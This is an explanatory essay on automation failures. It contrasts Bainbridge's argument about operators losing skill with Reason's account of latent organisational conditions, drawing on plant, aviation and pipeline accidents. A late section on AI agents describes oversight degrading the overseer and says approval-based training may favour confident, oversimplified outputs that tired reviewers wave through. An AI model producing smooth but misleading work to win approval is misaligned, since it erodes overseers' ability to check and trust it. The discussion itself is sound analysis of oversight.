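# Protecting Human Skill or Redesigning Systems: Where Automation Failures Begin and What to Fix First

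## What the dispute is about and where it came from

Power stations, chemical plants and airliners run under automatic control most of the time, while people watch and stand ready to step in. Sometimes the automation fails and the person who steps in makes matters worse. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), pointed to the skill people lose when a machine does their work. Another psychologist, James Reason, in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), pointed to decisions by designers, managers and regulators that weaken a system long before an operator makes a mistake. An organisation with a limited budget has to choose which problem to address first.

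In a hypothetical chemical plant, a column that separates solvents has run under computer control for a year without serious trouble. One night a pressure sensor drifts. The control program compensates until it no longer can, then shuts off and returns control to the operator on shift. She ran the column by hand for six years but has not done so since the computer was installed. She opens a valve too far, waits, sees the pressure drop too low, and closes the valve too far. Within ten minutes the pressure is swinging more than the sensor fault alone would have caused, and solvent vapour escapes. Investigators later find that the maintenance department had twice put off replacing the sensor, that the company had closed its training simulator to save money, and that the alarm screen had shown forty warnings at once.

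When people ask what failed, they usually call the answer the "locus of failure", a phrase that conflates three questions: where the causes lie, where the next unit of money or effort should go, and who should answer for the harm.

Everything on the inquiry's list was a cause of the release, including the operator's valve movements. James Reason held that disasters in complex systems generally happen when several causes combine, each necessary and none sufficient. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask for *the* cause of the release, but one can still ask which kinds of cause recur across many accidents.

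Which remedy to fund first depends on what each one costs and how well it works, as well as on what went wrong last time. Suppose the column trips f times a year, the operator mishandles a fraction p of the take-overs, and each mishandled take-over costs L. The expected yearly loss is f × p × L. With two trips a year, half of the take-overs mishandled, and a loss of £1 million each time, the expected loss is £1 million a year. Sensor maintenance that halves f would save £500,000 a year, and so would regular practice that halves p. If the maintenance costs £300,000 a year and the practice £60,000, the practice should come first, even if everyone agrees that the neglected sensor started the accident.

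Who should apologise, pay compensation or lose a licence is a separate question, which depends on what people knew, could have done and had a duty to do. The operator made the last mistake before the release, but she may owe nobody anything if her job gave her no way to practise her skills.

So one person can give three different answers without contradiction. The plant's safety engineer might trace the causes mainly to management, want the money spent on simulator hours because nobody can replace the alarm screen before the next long shutdown, and think that the company should compensate the neighbours. A colleague might see the operator's overcorrection as the main cause and therefore prefer an automatic shutdown, which would not depend on the operator's response.

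### Terms, and a confusion about skill

The *operator* is the person who runs, monitors or checks an automated system, such as a pilot, control-room worker, clinician or reviewer of AI output. *Take-over* is the moment when the operator must do the task because the automation has failed or met a case it cannot handle.

An *active failure* is an error or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the system that has an immediate effect, such as the first turn of the valve. A *latent condition* is a weakness created by earlier decisions about design, management or maintenance that does harm only when something triggers it. The worn sensor, the closed simulator and the crowded alarm screen are latent conditions. Reason used the term "latent failure" in his 1990 papers. According to Larouzee and Le Coze's history of his accident models, *Good and bad reasons* (2020), he changed it on the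 advice of the engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been an error. For example, closing the simulator may have been a sensible choice given what the managers knew. It would still be one of the causes, but perhaps nobody would deserve blame for it.

*Defences* are the barriers, alarms, procedures and people that stand between a hazard and harm. The operator is therefore both one of the plant's defences and a possible source of active failures. In a 1997 passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Reason himself remarked that the productive and protective parts of a system are often hard to tell apart, and gave pilots, air traffic controllers and train drivers as examples.

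Two more terms come from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. The *person approach* explains accidents by unsafe acts of people at the "sharp end", who deal directly with the patient or the process, and attributes those acts to forgetfulness, inattention and similar failings. The *system approach* treats errors as consequences of the conditions in which people work, and aims to strengthen the defences against them.

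Bainbridge argues that automation takes skill away from people. Although she writes about operators' physical and mental skills, her argument differs from the person approach, which finds a defect in the individual. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring, she wrote, "may now be an inexperienced one". A conscientious operator gets no more practice than a lazy one if the computer does all the controlling. Bainbridge (1998), in *Processes underlying human performance*, also defined skilled behaviour as efficient and adapted to the circumstances, and she treated training as part of system design. If skill is partly a fit between a person and a set of tasks, then redesigning the tasks alters the skill.

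The confusion persists partly because both sides of the dispute call for training. *Perspectives on Human Error*, an account of how researchers and the public explain failure, describes what people call for once they have decided that erratic individuals caused an accident. They want to remove the culprits from practice, retrain the others, urge everyone to try harder, and regiment the work with policies, procedures and automation. Retraining ordered for that reason is a reprimand, which makes it a different measure from giving every operator practice hours before anything has gone wrong, even if both use the same simulator. A company that automates because its people seem unreliable also gives them less practice, so they may well seem even less reliable the next time they have to take over.

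### Two careers that crossed

Both lines of work began with close ties to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at the Risø National Laboratory who studied how technicians and control-room staff find faults. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania made that subject urgent, and a series of conferences brought psychologists and engineers together. Seven of the works Bainbridge cites, including one of her own, are chapters in a 1981 book on detecting system failures that Rasmussen edited with the American engineer William Rouse.

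Bainbridge is not a follower of Rasmussen and has objected strongly when others place her work within his ideas. She trained in Ted Crossman's group at Oxford in the early 1960s, where she followed paper-mill operators around and noted what they did. In her view, Rasmussen's models leave out how an operator builds up an overview of a changing situation. Someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that overview, among other things. She presented "Ironies of Automation" as an uninvited talk at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden in September 1982, and the control-engineering journal *Automatica* printed a revised, five-page version the next year.

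Reason came to the subject from further away, having written his 1967 doctoral thesis on motion sickness and sensory disorientation. Larouzee and Le Coze retell his story of how he turned to studying error. One afternoon in the early 1970s, while he was making tea and a noisy cat was demanding food, he spooned the cat food into the teapot. The mistake interested him because it was not random. He was doing two similar jobs at once, and an action from one had slipped into the other. He began to record his everyday slips and soon had his wife and students doing the same. To sort the results he borrowed Rasmussen's three levels of mental activity (practised routine, the application of rules, and reasoning from knowledge). But while Reason classified errors, Rasmussen was more inclined to see them as a side effect of the way people adapt to their work, a view that makes eliminating them unrealistic.

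Reason's move from studying everyday slips to studying disasters took most of the 1980s. In 1981, he met Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, at a conference on human error. Nuclear engineers work with "defence in depth", in which several barriers stand one behind another so that no single fault can cause a release. One evening in 1987, when Reason was struggling with a book on human error, Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. This was the first version of the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident can happen only when there is a path through the weaknesses in successive defences. *From theory to practice*, which draws on 2014 interviews with both men, attributes the model's success more to this joint development of ideas than to industry adopting a psychologist's work.

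Major accidents also drew attention to design and management. Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* all happened between 1984 and 1986. Reason gave special weight to two British inquiries, into the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross Underground station. As he read them, both turned away from the usual focus on front-line staff and concluded that these staff had inherited defects from poor design and bad management.

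### Did they disagree?

Bainbridge and Reason seem never to have argued with each other in print. In 1987 Rasmussen, Keith Duncan and Jacques Leplat edited *New Technology and Human Error*, which contains a chapter by Reason on mistakes in planning and a reprint of Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge's bibliography, *References*, lists Reason's chapter and two of his books.

Reason took up Bainbridge's ideas in his 1990 book *Human Error* (a different work from the medical article of the same name). Chapter 7, titled *Latent errors and systems disasters*, grants that operators "can, and frequently do, make errors" when they try to bring a system back under control, as happened at the invented plant, but holds that many of the root causes were there beforehand. It cites Bainbridge in support. A University of New Mexico course for health workers, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*,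 summarises Reason's account of latent errors. According to the summary, systems have become more automated, more complex and better defended, and in the process more opaque to the people who use them. The summary then gives Bainbridge's ironies, citing the 1987 reprint. Designers' errors contribute to later accidents, and a designer who tries to eliminate the human still leaves that human whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Both points concern designers, whose errors can lie dormant for years and so fit Reason's idea of a latent error.

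The summary is second-hand, but it fits the rest of what Reason published that year. His Royal Society paper does not cite Bainbridge, but it describes operators who have become remote from the processes they nominally control and do little more than monitor them. It also lists poor training among the results of bad decisions higher up. In Reason's terms, the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge is a latent condition or the direct result of one, so there is little disagreement between them about causes.

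Reason and Bainbridge do differ on how to spend money. Reason expected that finding and fixing latent failures would do more for safety than local efforts to reduce active ones. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Neither wrote with the other's advice in mind. A rich plant could follow both, but a plant that can afford only one project this year has to choose.

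Later readers have tended to combine Bainbridge's and Reason's arguments. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), an article for practitioners, explains the irony about designers using Reason's idea of latent errors. The closest thing to a split is in the work of Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, who had both criticised Reason's Swiss cheese model as too linear a picture of accidents and later returned to Bainbridge in *The ironies of human factors* (2025). But that paper criticises the human-factors profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability even though, in their view, few of its solutions would work without that variation. The paper defends operators but leaves open whether funding should go to training or management.

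In *A review of literature*, the sociologist Maurizio Catino (2008) draws a sharper contrast between an *individual blame logic*, which looks for the guilty people after an accident, and an *organizational function logic*, which looks for the organisational factors that made it more likely. He finds that scientists prefer the second, although the first usually prevails in practice. This is a judgement from a literature review, not a count of cases, but examples are easy to find. The British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for shortfalls that its faulty Horizon accounting software had produced. Reason's Royal Society paper is now part of the evidence in the public inquiry into that affair.

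Bainbridge belongs with Reason on the organisational side of Catino's contrast between individual blame and organisational explanation. She does not look for a guilty person, and she attributes a botched take-over to a design that left the operator without practice, which is an organisational explanation by Catino's own definition. His contrast also concerns how people explain an accident and whom they hold to account. An investigator who follows the organisational logic fully may recommend manual practice, a new alarm system or a different maintenance budget, and the logic does not determine which to choose.

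Looking higher up the organisation does not end blame either. Larouzee and Le Coze quote a 2004 warning from Young and colleagues that investigations based on Reason's model can become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even where ordinary human error was the main contributor. Reason had raised a similar concern in 1997, when he wrote that the pendulum may have swung too far towards causes remote in time and place from the accident.

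## The case for protecting operators' skill

Bainbridge argues that the designer automates as much as possible and may leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. The most important of these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The case for protecting operators' skill is that automation makes people worse at both.

### How monitoring wears skill away

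Operators who take over from automation often have to control the process by hand. Earlier studies had found that experienced operators could move a process smoothly from one steady level to another with very few control movements, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge held that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine points of gain (how far to move the control) and timing (when to move it).

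Simple arithmetic shows why gain and timing matter. Suppose the pressure in a vessel is 10 units too high. An operator who judges the gain correctly removes the whole error in one move. One who always moves the valve 2.2 times as far as needed sends the pressure 12 units too low, then 14.4 too high, then 17.3 too low, so each correction leaves a larger error. Bad timing can do similar damage even when the gain is right. If each correction responds to the previous reading instead of the current one, the error runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and then repeats.

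An experienced operator can also act on a prediction of how the plant will respond, which engineers call open-loop control. An operator who is out of practice has to adjust a valve, wait and check the result. If the pressure then moves the wrong way, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the adjustment. Correcting her own mistakes adds to her work when something is probably already wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling. An operator taking over from automation therefore needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

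She also has to work out what has gone wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, she must devise a response from what she knows about the plant. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that readers once passed an exam in and have ignored since. Bainbridge adds that people develop knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Trainees who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises have no framework to fit it into, so they will probably neither understand nor remember much of it.

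Even an operator who has kept her skill and knowledge is at a disadvantage if she has only been watching. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a current picture of it in her head, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It holds her predictions and decisions, including what she plans to do next, more than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a failed computer within two minutes must act on very little information.

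Nuclear regulators now plan for that delay. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the expectation that safety will not depend on operators for roughly the first 30 minutes of a disturbance. The figure is based on the premise that operators are most likely to err at the start, when they face stress, many alarms and a situation they do not yet understand, and not on measurements of how long people need. The guide accepts that a crane driver might need much less time, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, and the right action is always to stop. The first of those reasons reflects Bainbridge's distinction between controlling and monitoring.

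In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but when it failed, people performed worse and knew less about the state of the system. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their analysis lacked studies of professional operators in realistic settings, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the effect when they tested trained crews in a nuclear simulation.

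Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed in that simulation, while the computerised procedures helping the crew kept working. This is a good objection, because the worry is about automation failing. The crews' own ratings also pointed towards the lumberjack effect. But the effect remains unproven among experts, the people whose skill is in question.

Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's predictions with later accidents in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). In one, on a cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then widened its steering limits, which silenced the alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply, switched to manual steering and set off larger and larger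 swings, until the ship leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge predicted swings like these, but nothing in the account shows that the mate had once steered well and then lost the skill. He did not know what settings his superiors had chosen, so the lack of a current picture of what the system was doing explains the accident better than lost skill does.

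### Why watching is not an easy job

Bainbridge doubted that an operator could even be relied on to watch for trouble and call for help. She cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Audible alarms are therefore needed, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system breaks. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

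Experiments on vigilance go back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. As Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, he found that people detected fewer targets after the first half hour. A break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch become less able to tell signals from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop paying attention.

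Half an hour is also only an approximate limit. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a study of detecting the decline from brain recordings, places it typically in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the loss in the first 15. Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" is too strong for results like these, in which people miss more signals but not all of them. Her practical advice still holds, though, because a fault that occurs once a year gives the person watching for it almost no feedback.

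Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company automated because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what she should judge them by. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They act faster than people can review, repeated approval requests turn review into a reflex, and reviewers may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the output.

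Such a job is also both boring and responsible, which Bainbridge considered one of the worst combinations. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because skilled operators know they can cope if they have to take over. One could also see switching to manual as the operators' own way of practising.

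### The generational warning

In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported, in a single sentence, some concern that the automated systems of the day were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. A plant's safety record may stay good for twenty years after automation partly because its operators learned the process beforehand. As they retire, the equipment stays the same and the record still looks good, so managers get no warning until a manual take-over goes wrong.

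The warning also applies to training, because the amount of practice that keeps veterans competent may be far too small for the people who replace them. Newcomers who have only ever watched the process must learn to control it from the beginning, whereas a rusty veteran needs a refresher.

Automation can also hide an existing weakness, as Strauch found when he examined the 1994 crash of a turboprop airliner on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. The captain had failed two qualifying examinations, both times having trouble with instrument approaches, and had passed each on the second attempt. On his new aircraft, he usually let the autopilot fly those approaches. But the autopilot did not control airspeed, and on the night of the crash, with no view outside, he let the aircraft slow until it stalled.

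People who learn a profession with AI from the first day could be in the newcomer's position. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed articles and Reddit discussions by software interface designers. They found much enthusiasm for AI and some fear of losing critical skills, and they cite earlier research in which the concern was greatest for junior designers. The study is evidence of what practitioners expect, but it did not measure anyone's skill.

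### Choosing a remedy by time and cost

Bainbridge did not prescribe training for every plant. Her advice depends mainly on how much time a failure leaves and what it costs to stop, and one can arrange it as a procedure:

1. If shutting down is simple and cheap, let the automation do it. Nobody then has to take over.
2. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, install a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the plant.
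3. If the failure is slower but still leaves little time, train operators in set responses until they can carry them out without working them out. If there are too many actions for the time available, automate some of them.
4. If the plant can wait several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening, she can shut it down by hand.

Wherever manual work remains, someone has to keep up the skill for it. Bainbridge first suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time every shift. If people find that "laughable", she wrote, the operators need a simulator to practise on. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to diagnose faults that show in a steady reading, but faults that show only as a change over time require a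 simulator with changing readings. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get much of this practice in their normal work, because they spend the day controlling and thinking about the process, while the owner of a plant that hardly ever fails has to pay for separate training.

The solvent column in the hypothetical chemical plant had two take-overs a year. Each mishandled one cost £1 million, and practice at £60,000 a year cut the mishandled share from a half to a quarter. With practice, take-overs cost the company 2 × ¼ × £1 million + £60,000, or £560,000 a year. If the column shut itself down instead, the company would pay for two stops a year. Ignoring the price of the equipment, automatic shutdown is cheaper if a stop costs less than £280,000. If a stop means losing a day's output worth £100,000, the column should shut itself down, and the operator's skill at rescuing it no longer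 matters much.

Suppose the column feeds a reactor whose contents set solid when the flow stops. Each stop costs £600,000, so the column has to keep running, and the right response to a fault depends on how much time there is. If a loss of cooling water would push the pressure past its limit in eight seconds, only an automatic device can cut the heat soon enough. The drifting sensor might leave three minutes. The operator could learn by heart to hold the pressure valve at its last good setting and reduce the heat by a fixed amount. This would not fix the fault, but it would give her time to compare the pressure reading with the temperatures in the column and discover that the sensor is wrong.

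Ten minutes of manual control each shift would maintain the operator's skill at judging how much to adjust the controls and when. It would not prepare her for the drifting sensor, because the sensor works on almost every shift. To rehearse the two emergency moves and the diagnosis, she needs the simulator that the company closed.

ONR gives much more of this work to machines. It expects automatic protection against faults that need action within about 30 minutes, whereas Bainbridge would have left some of the slower ones to a practised operator. Operators should not be able to cancel a safety system that is working correctly, though they may start one early or try to restore one that has failed. The Western European regulators' association, whose standards the guide quotes, allows a reactor design to rely on earlier human action only if this is justified and staff regularly practise the procedure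 in a full-scope simulator. The rule reduces reliance on quick reactions, but people may still have to diagnose the fault and deal with it after the first half hour.

### Faults that nobody has foreseen

Bainbridge herself pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Engineers may not know how the system would behave even in a fault they can predict, if that fault has never happened. She therefore recommended training operators in general strategies instead of specific responses. An instructor can present an unfamiliar rare event so that the trainee practises solving a problem from the available information. Operators still need this training when they have written procedures, because procedures cannot cover every possibility either. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

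She offers no experiment showing that people trained this way do better with a fault no one has seen before. One of Strauch's cases shows what can happen without such an ability. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost immediately in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours, the controllers blamed a gap in the flow of oil, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which forced more oil out through the break. They called in their supervisors, who made the same mistake. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor without practice would be no better at taking over.

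The investigators found that the controllers' simulator training had become routine and had not prepared them for what happened. This is evidence against repeating familiar scenarios. It doesn't show whether general strategies would have worked, because nothing suggests that the controllers had been taught any.

### Whose job it is to protect skill

Bainbridge wanted to protect the skill of individuals, but she wrote that designers' errors "can be a major source of operating problems", and many of her remedies are instructions to engineers. She wanted automation to fail obviously instead of gradually, and to report unusual movements that it is correcting, because the corrections can otherwise hide a fault until it is beyond control. If a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.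 She also discussed how computers could assist human decisions, and ended by suggesting that a solution may take "even greater technological ingenuity" than ordinary automation.

Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP flight from Taipei to San Francisco on which one engine lost power. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections, which it did not report to the crew. When it reached its limit, it disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew recovered seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea. The investigators faulted the captain for, among other things, failing to monitor his instruments. On Bainbridge's principles, an autopilot that had reported its growing corrections would have given him a better chance.

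Hollnagel and Dekker raise a different objection to relying on training. In *The ironies of human factors* they argue that training can force people to fit a machine, and they use the old comparison with Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. The objection is fair when a course is used to make up for a confusing control panel. It has less force against Bainbridge, who would first decide whether a person should have the task at all. Hollnagel and Dekker also accept that some training of this kind is necessary. They criticise Boeing for insisting that pilots who moved to the 737 MAX needed no extra training, even though the aircraft had software the pilots had never heard of that could push its nose down.

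### Why the problem has lasted

Regular manual control, the simplest of Bainbridge's remedies, works only if managers allow it. Strauch describes an airline that told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. In 2013 one of its Boeing 777s approached San Francisco too slowly and hit the edge of the runway. The crew had not realised that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling the speed. The industry already had reports on accidents in New York in 1984 and Amsterdam in 2009 in which crews had also failed to watch their airspeed.

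Strauch attributes much of this to money. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to provide more than the regulator requires, and no rule specified how much manual operation people should get. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept adding functions faster than training could cover them. According to a 2013 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, pilots in many cases taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. They could be fully qualified without being expert in the system they were operating.

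Strauch expects the ironies to persist as long as machines are imperfect and the public wants a person in reserve, but he reports that flying became much safer. The United States had two or three major air transport accidents in a typical year around 1983, whereas the 777 crash was still its most recent fatal commercial jet accident when he wrote. The reasons he gives include better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Accidents became rarer while automation spread, which makes it harder to use the ironies as an argument against automation, since they concern the failures that remain. Strauch also chose his cases because they fit Bainbridge's predictions, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

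### The argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same case to people who supervise AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Gain and timing hardly matter, since nobody steers an agent by hand, but the rest of the 1983 argument still applies. A programmer who leaves the coding to an agent loses touch with the code she has to review. A beginner may never learn enough to review it. The agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than either of them can read, and asks for approval so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

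Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that the plants Bainbridge described did not have, because industrial controllers in 1983 did not adapt to their operators' inattention. Developers commonly use people's approval to train AI systems and to judge how well they work. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review less likely.

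They argue that companies now leave almost the whole burden to users, telling them to double-check the output without giving them the means to do so. They would divide the work between developers, who build the agents, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's output, require an explicit check before an action with serious consequences, and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Deployers could have staff regularly do the task without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted work, enforce breaks, and drop output targets that discourage careful review.

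Deployers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses them might get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to evaluate staff. The measure would then become an example of the person approach, and reviewers would have good reason to resist it.

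Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. But a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but users rarely study explanations closely, may trust the system too much because of them, and will still get tired. The third is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway. This reply shows why people need to oversee agents for now, but it doesn't show that they can do it well, even with all this support.

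How quickly overseers get worse is also uncertain. Much of the evidence in the paper comes from personal reports, studies of over-reliance on AI, and early work on the brain activity of people who write essays with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who work repeatedly with increasingly autonomous agents, notes that researchers understand less about how the quality of oversight changes during continued use. Employers could help fill that gap by recording how many planted errors each reviewer catches in the first month and again a year later.

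## The case for changing the organisation

Most of Bainbridge's remedies need approval from someone who does not operate the system. An operator cannot reopen a training simulator, and a person who reviews AI output cannot remove the target that makes her hurry. Reason's argument starts with the designers and managers who can make such changes and whose decisions shape the work.

### How layers of protection hide trouble

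By the late 1980s, engineers had protected many hazardous plants so well that no single fault or mistake could destroy them. Reason considered this an enormous achievement with a serious drawback, because elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. Everyone notices when a plant's only barrier breaks, but one of four can stay broken for months while production continues as usual. In the hypothetical chemical plant, nothing looked wrong while the control program could compensate for the drifting sensor.

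Weaknesses can therefore accumulate. Reason compared them to pathogens that live in the body and do no harm until stress or a poison allows them to cause disease. He assumed that the more weaknesses a system contains, the more likely it is that some combination of them will meet its trigger. Complex systems can contain more weaknesses, but simple systems need fewer to produce an accident because they have fewer defences. People high up in an organisation can also create more weaknesses than people lower down. For example, an operator can leave one valve open, but a director can cut maintenance for every valve on the site.

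Triggers are hard to foresee. The night before the *Challenger* launch was unusually cold. At Zeebrugge, a very high tide and an unsuitable berth left the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* lying nose-down. But an inspector can find latent conditions, such as a worn sensor or an understaffed shift, on any working day. Reason concluded that safety specialists should spend more time on these conditions, and he cited nuclear-industry figures in which operators started only a small share of the problems.

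Reason also admitted that the pathogen comparison was "far from being a workable theory". An older theory, that certain people are prone to accidents, failed when researchers found that the membership of the group with the most accidents kept changing. Reason thought his own idea would fail too if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after an accident. The idea needed warning signs that a company could measure beforehand, and evidence that systems with more of those signs have more accidents. This test is hard to pass because almost every plant has overdue repairs and tired staff, but few have a disaster.

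### One budget cut, from the boardroom to the valve

Reason, working with Wreathall, divided any productive system into five elements to trace how a decision reaches the controls. The *decision makers* are the system's designers and senior executives, who set its goals and share out money, equipment, people and time. Suppose orders at the chemical plant are falling, and the directors tell the site to spend 10 per cent less next year without mentioning safety.

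*Line management* consists of the heads of departments such as training, maintenance and operations, who turn the directors' figure into specific cuts. The training manager closes the simulator, the maintenance manager puts off replacing sensors that still work, and the operations manager leaves a night-shift vacancy unfilled.

These cuts alter the *preconditions* of the work, by which Reason meant reliable equipment and a workforce that is skilled, alert, knowledgeable and motivated. By spring the sensor is drifting, the operator has not controlled the column by hand for a year, and she is covering two jobs. *Productive activities* are what people and machines do. When the control program shuts off, she commits the unsafe act of opening the valve too far. The *defences* should catch this error, but the alarm screen is showing forty warnings at once, and vapour escapes.

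The same cut could have led a tired operator covering two jobs to make a different mistake, such as silencing an alarm or calling for help too late. The operator's lack of time could also have come from bad scheduling or poor procedures instead of an unfilled vacancy. Reason described the links between management failings and working conditions as many-to-many, so an investigator cannot assume that tracing events backwards will lead to one culprit. He accepted that many decisions turn out to be mistaken even in the best-run organisations, and he wanted managers to detect the consequences and recover from them. By that standard, the directors' worst failing was that they never asked how the cut had affected the night shift.

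In this scheme, skill is one of the preconditions, and managers decide whether the operator gets any practice. The organisation is responsible for her lost skill, just as it is for the worn sensor. An organisational diagnosis can therefore lead to a remedy for individuals, since the obvious way to fix her clumsy take-over is to reopen the simulator.

### Types and tokens

The psychologist Patrick Hudson applied the distinction between types (general kinds) and tokens (particular instances) to accidents. Reason later used it to explain why repairs should be general. Deficient training, for example, is a type of failure. Its tokens include operators who do not understand the process, fail to recognise a hazard or are overloaded by a task that should be routine.

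Suppose ten operators work on the solvent column and six different faults could force any of them to take over. That makes sixty possible take-overs that could go wrong. Correcting one operator's response to a drifting sensor deals with one of them, while drilling the whole team in that fault deals with ten. A good simulator could help with all sixty, although Reason claimed only that repairing a type could "in principle" remove a large class of tokens.

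The distinction applies again at the next level down. Time pressure on the night shift is a token of poor scheduling, but it is also a type that can cause many different slips. Reason therefore wanted to remove the conditions that provoke unsafe acts. He called chasing the acts themselves "tokenism". He accepted that a targeted campaign can work for a recognisable act, such as failing to wear protective equipment, but thought that most unsafe acts were unforeseeable and some quite bizarre. In his article for doctors, Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes. If people swat them one at a time, more will come, so it is better to drain the swamps where they breed and build stronger defences against those that remain.

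Whether to fix the underlying organisational problems still depends on how many accidents they cause and what the repairs cost, and the type-token distinction doesn't measure either. If a single confusing valve handle causes most of a plant's errors, replacing it may be the best use of the money, even though that removes only one kind of mistake. "Deficient training" is also such a broad type that a manager can buy a course and claim to have fixed it.

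### Why production usually wins

Reason thought that safety and production were compatible in the long run but competed for money in the short run, and that production would usually win. Spending on output has a fairly certain result, while spending on safety does not, because chance plays a large part in accidents. If regular practice halves a plant's yearly risk of a serious release from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, a plant that keeps up the practice has a 77 per cent chance of five years without a release, compared with 59 per cent for a plant that drops it. A manager who drops the practice will therefore probably see no release in five years and can report the savings.

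Managers get news about production quickly, and it is pleasant when it is good, while good news about safety is just that no accidents have happened. When bad news about safety arrives, they may blame careless operators and point to the safety devices they have already installed. James Reason found these reactions understandable, but they stop people from looking for better remedies.

The effect can reach the person doing the job. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with her bow doors open. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recounts in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the first officer was supposed to check that the assistant boatswain had closed them, but left the car deck early because the company insisted on a strict schedule.

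An organisation can also receive a clear warning and do nothing. In 1984 a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas that killed at least 2,000 people. Two years earlier, according to Leveson, auditors from the parent company, Union Carbide, had reported leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and workers who cleaned filters without fitting the metal disks that back up a closed valve. The plant made none of the changes they recommended, and people still dispute whether the Indian subsidiary saw the full report. The chemical engineer in charge of the unit resigned over falling safety standards a year before the disaster, and an electrical engineer replaced him.

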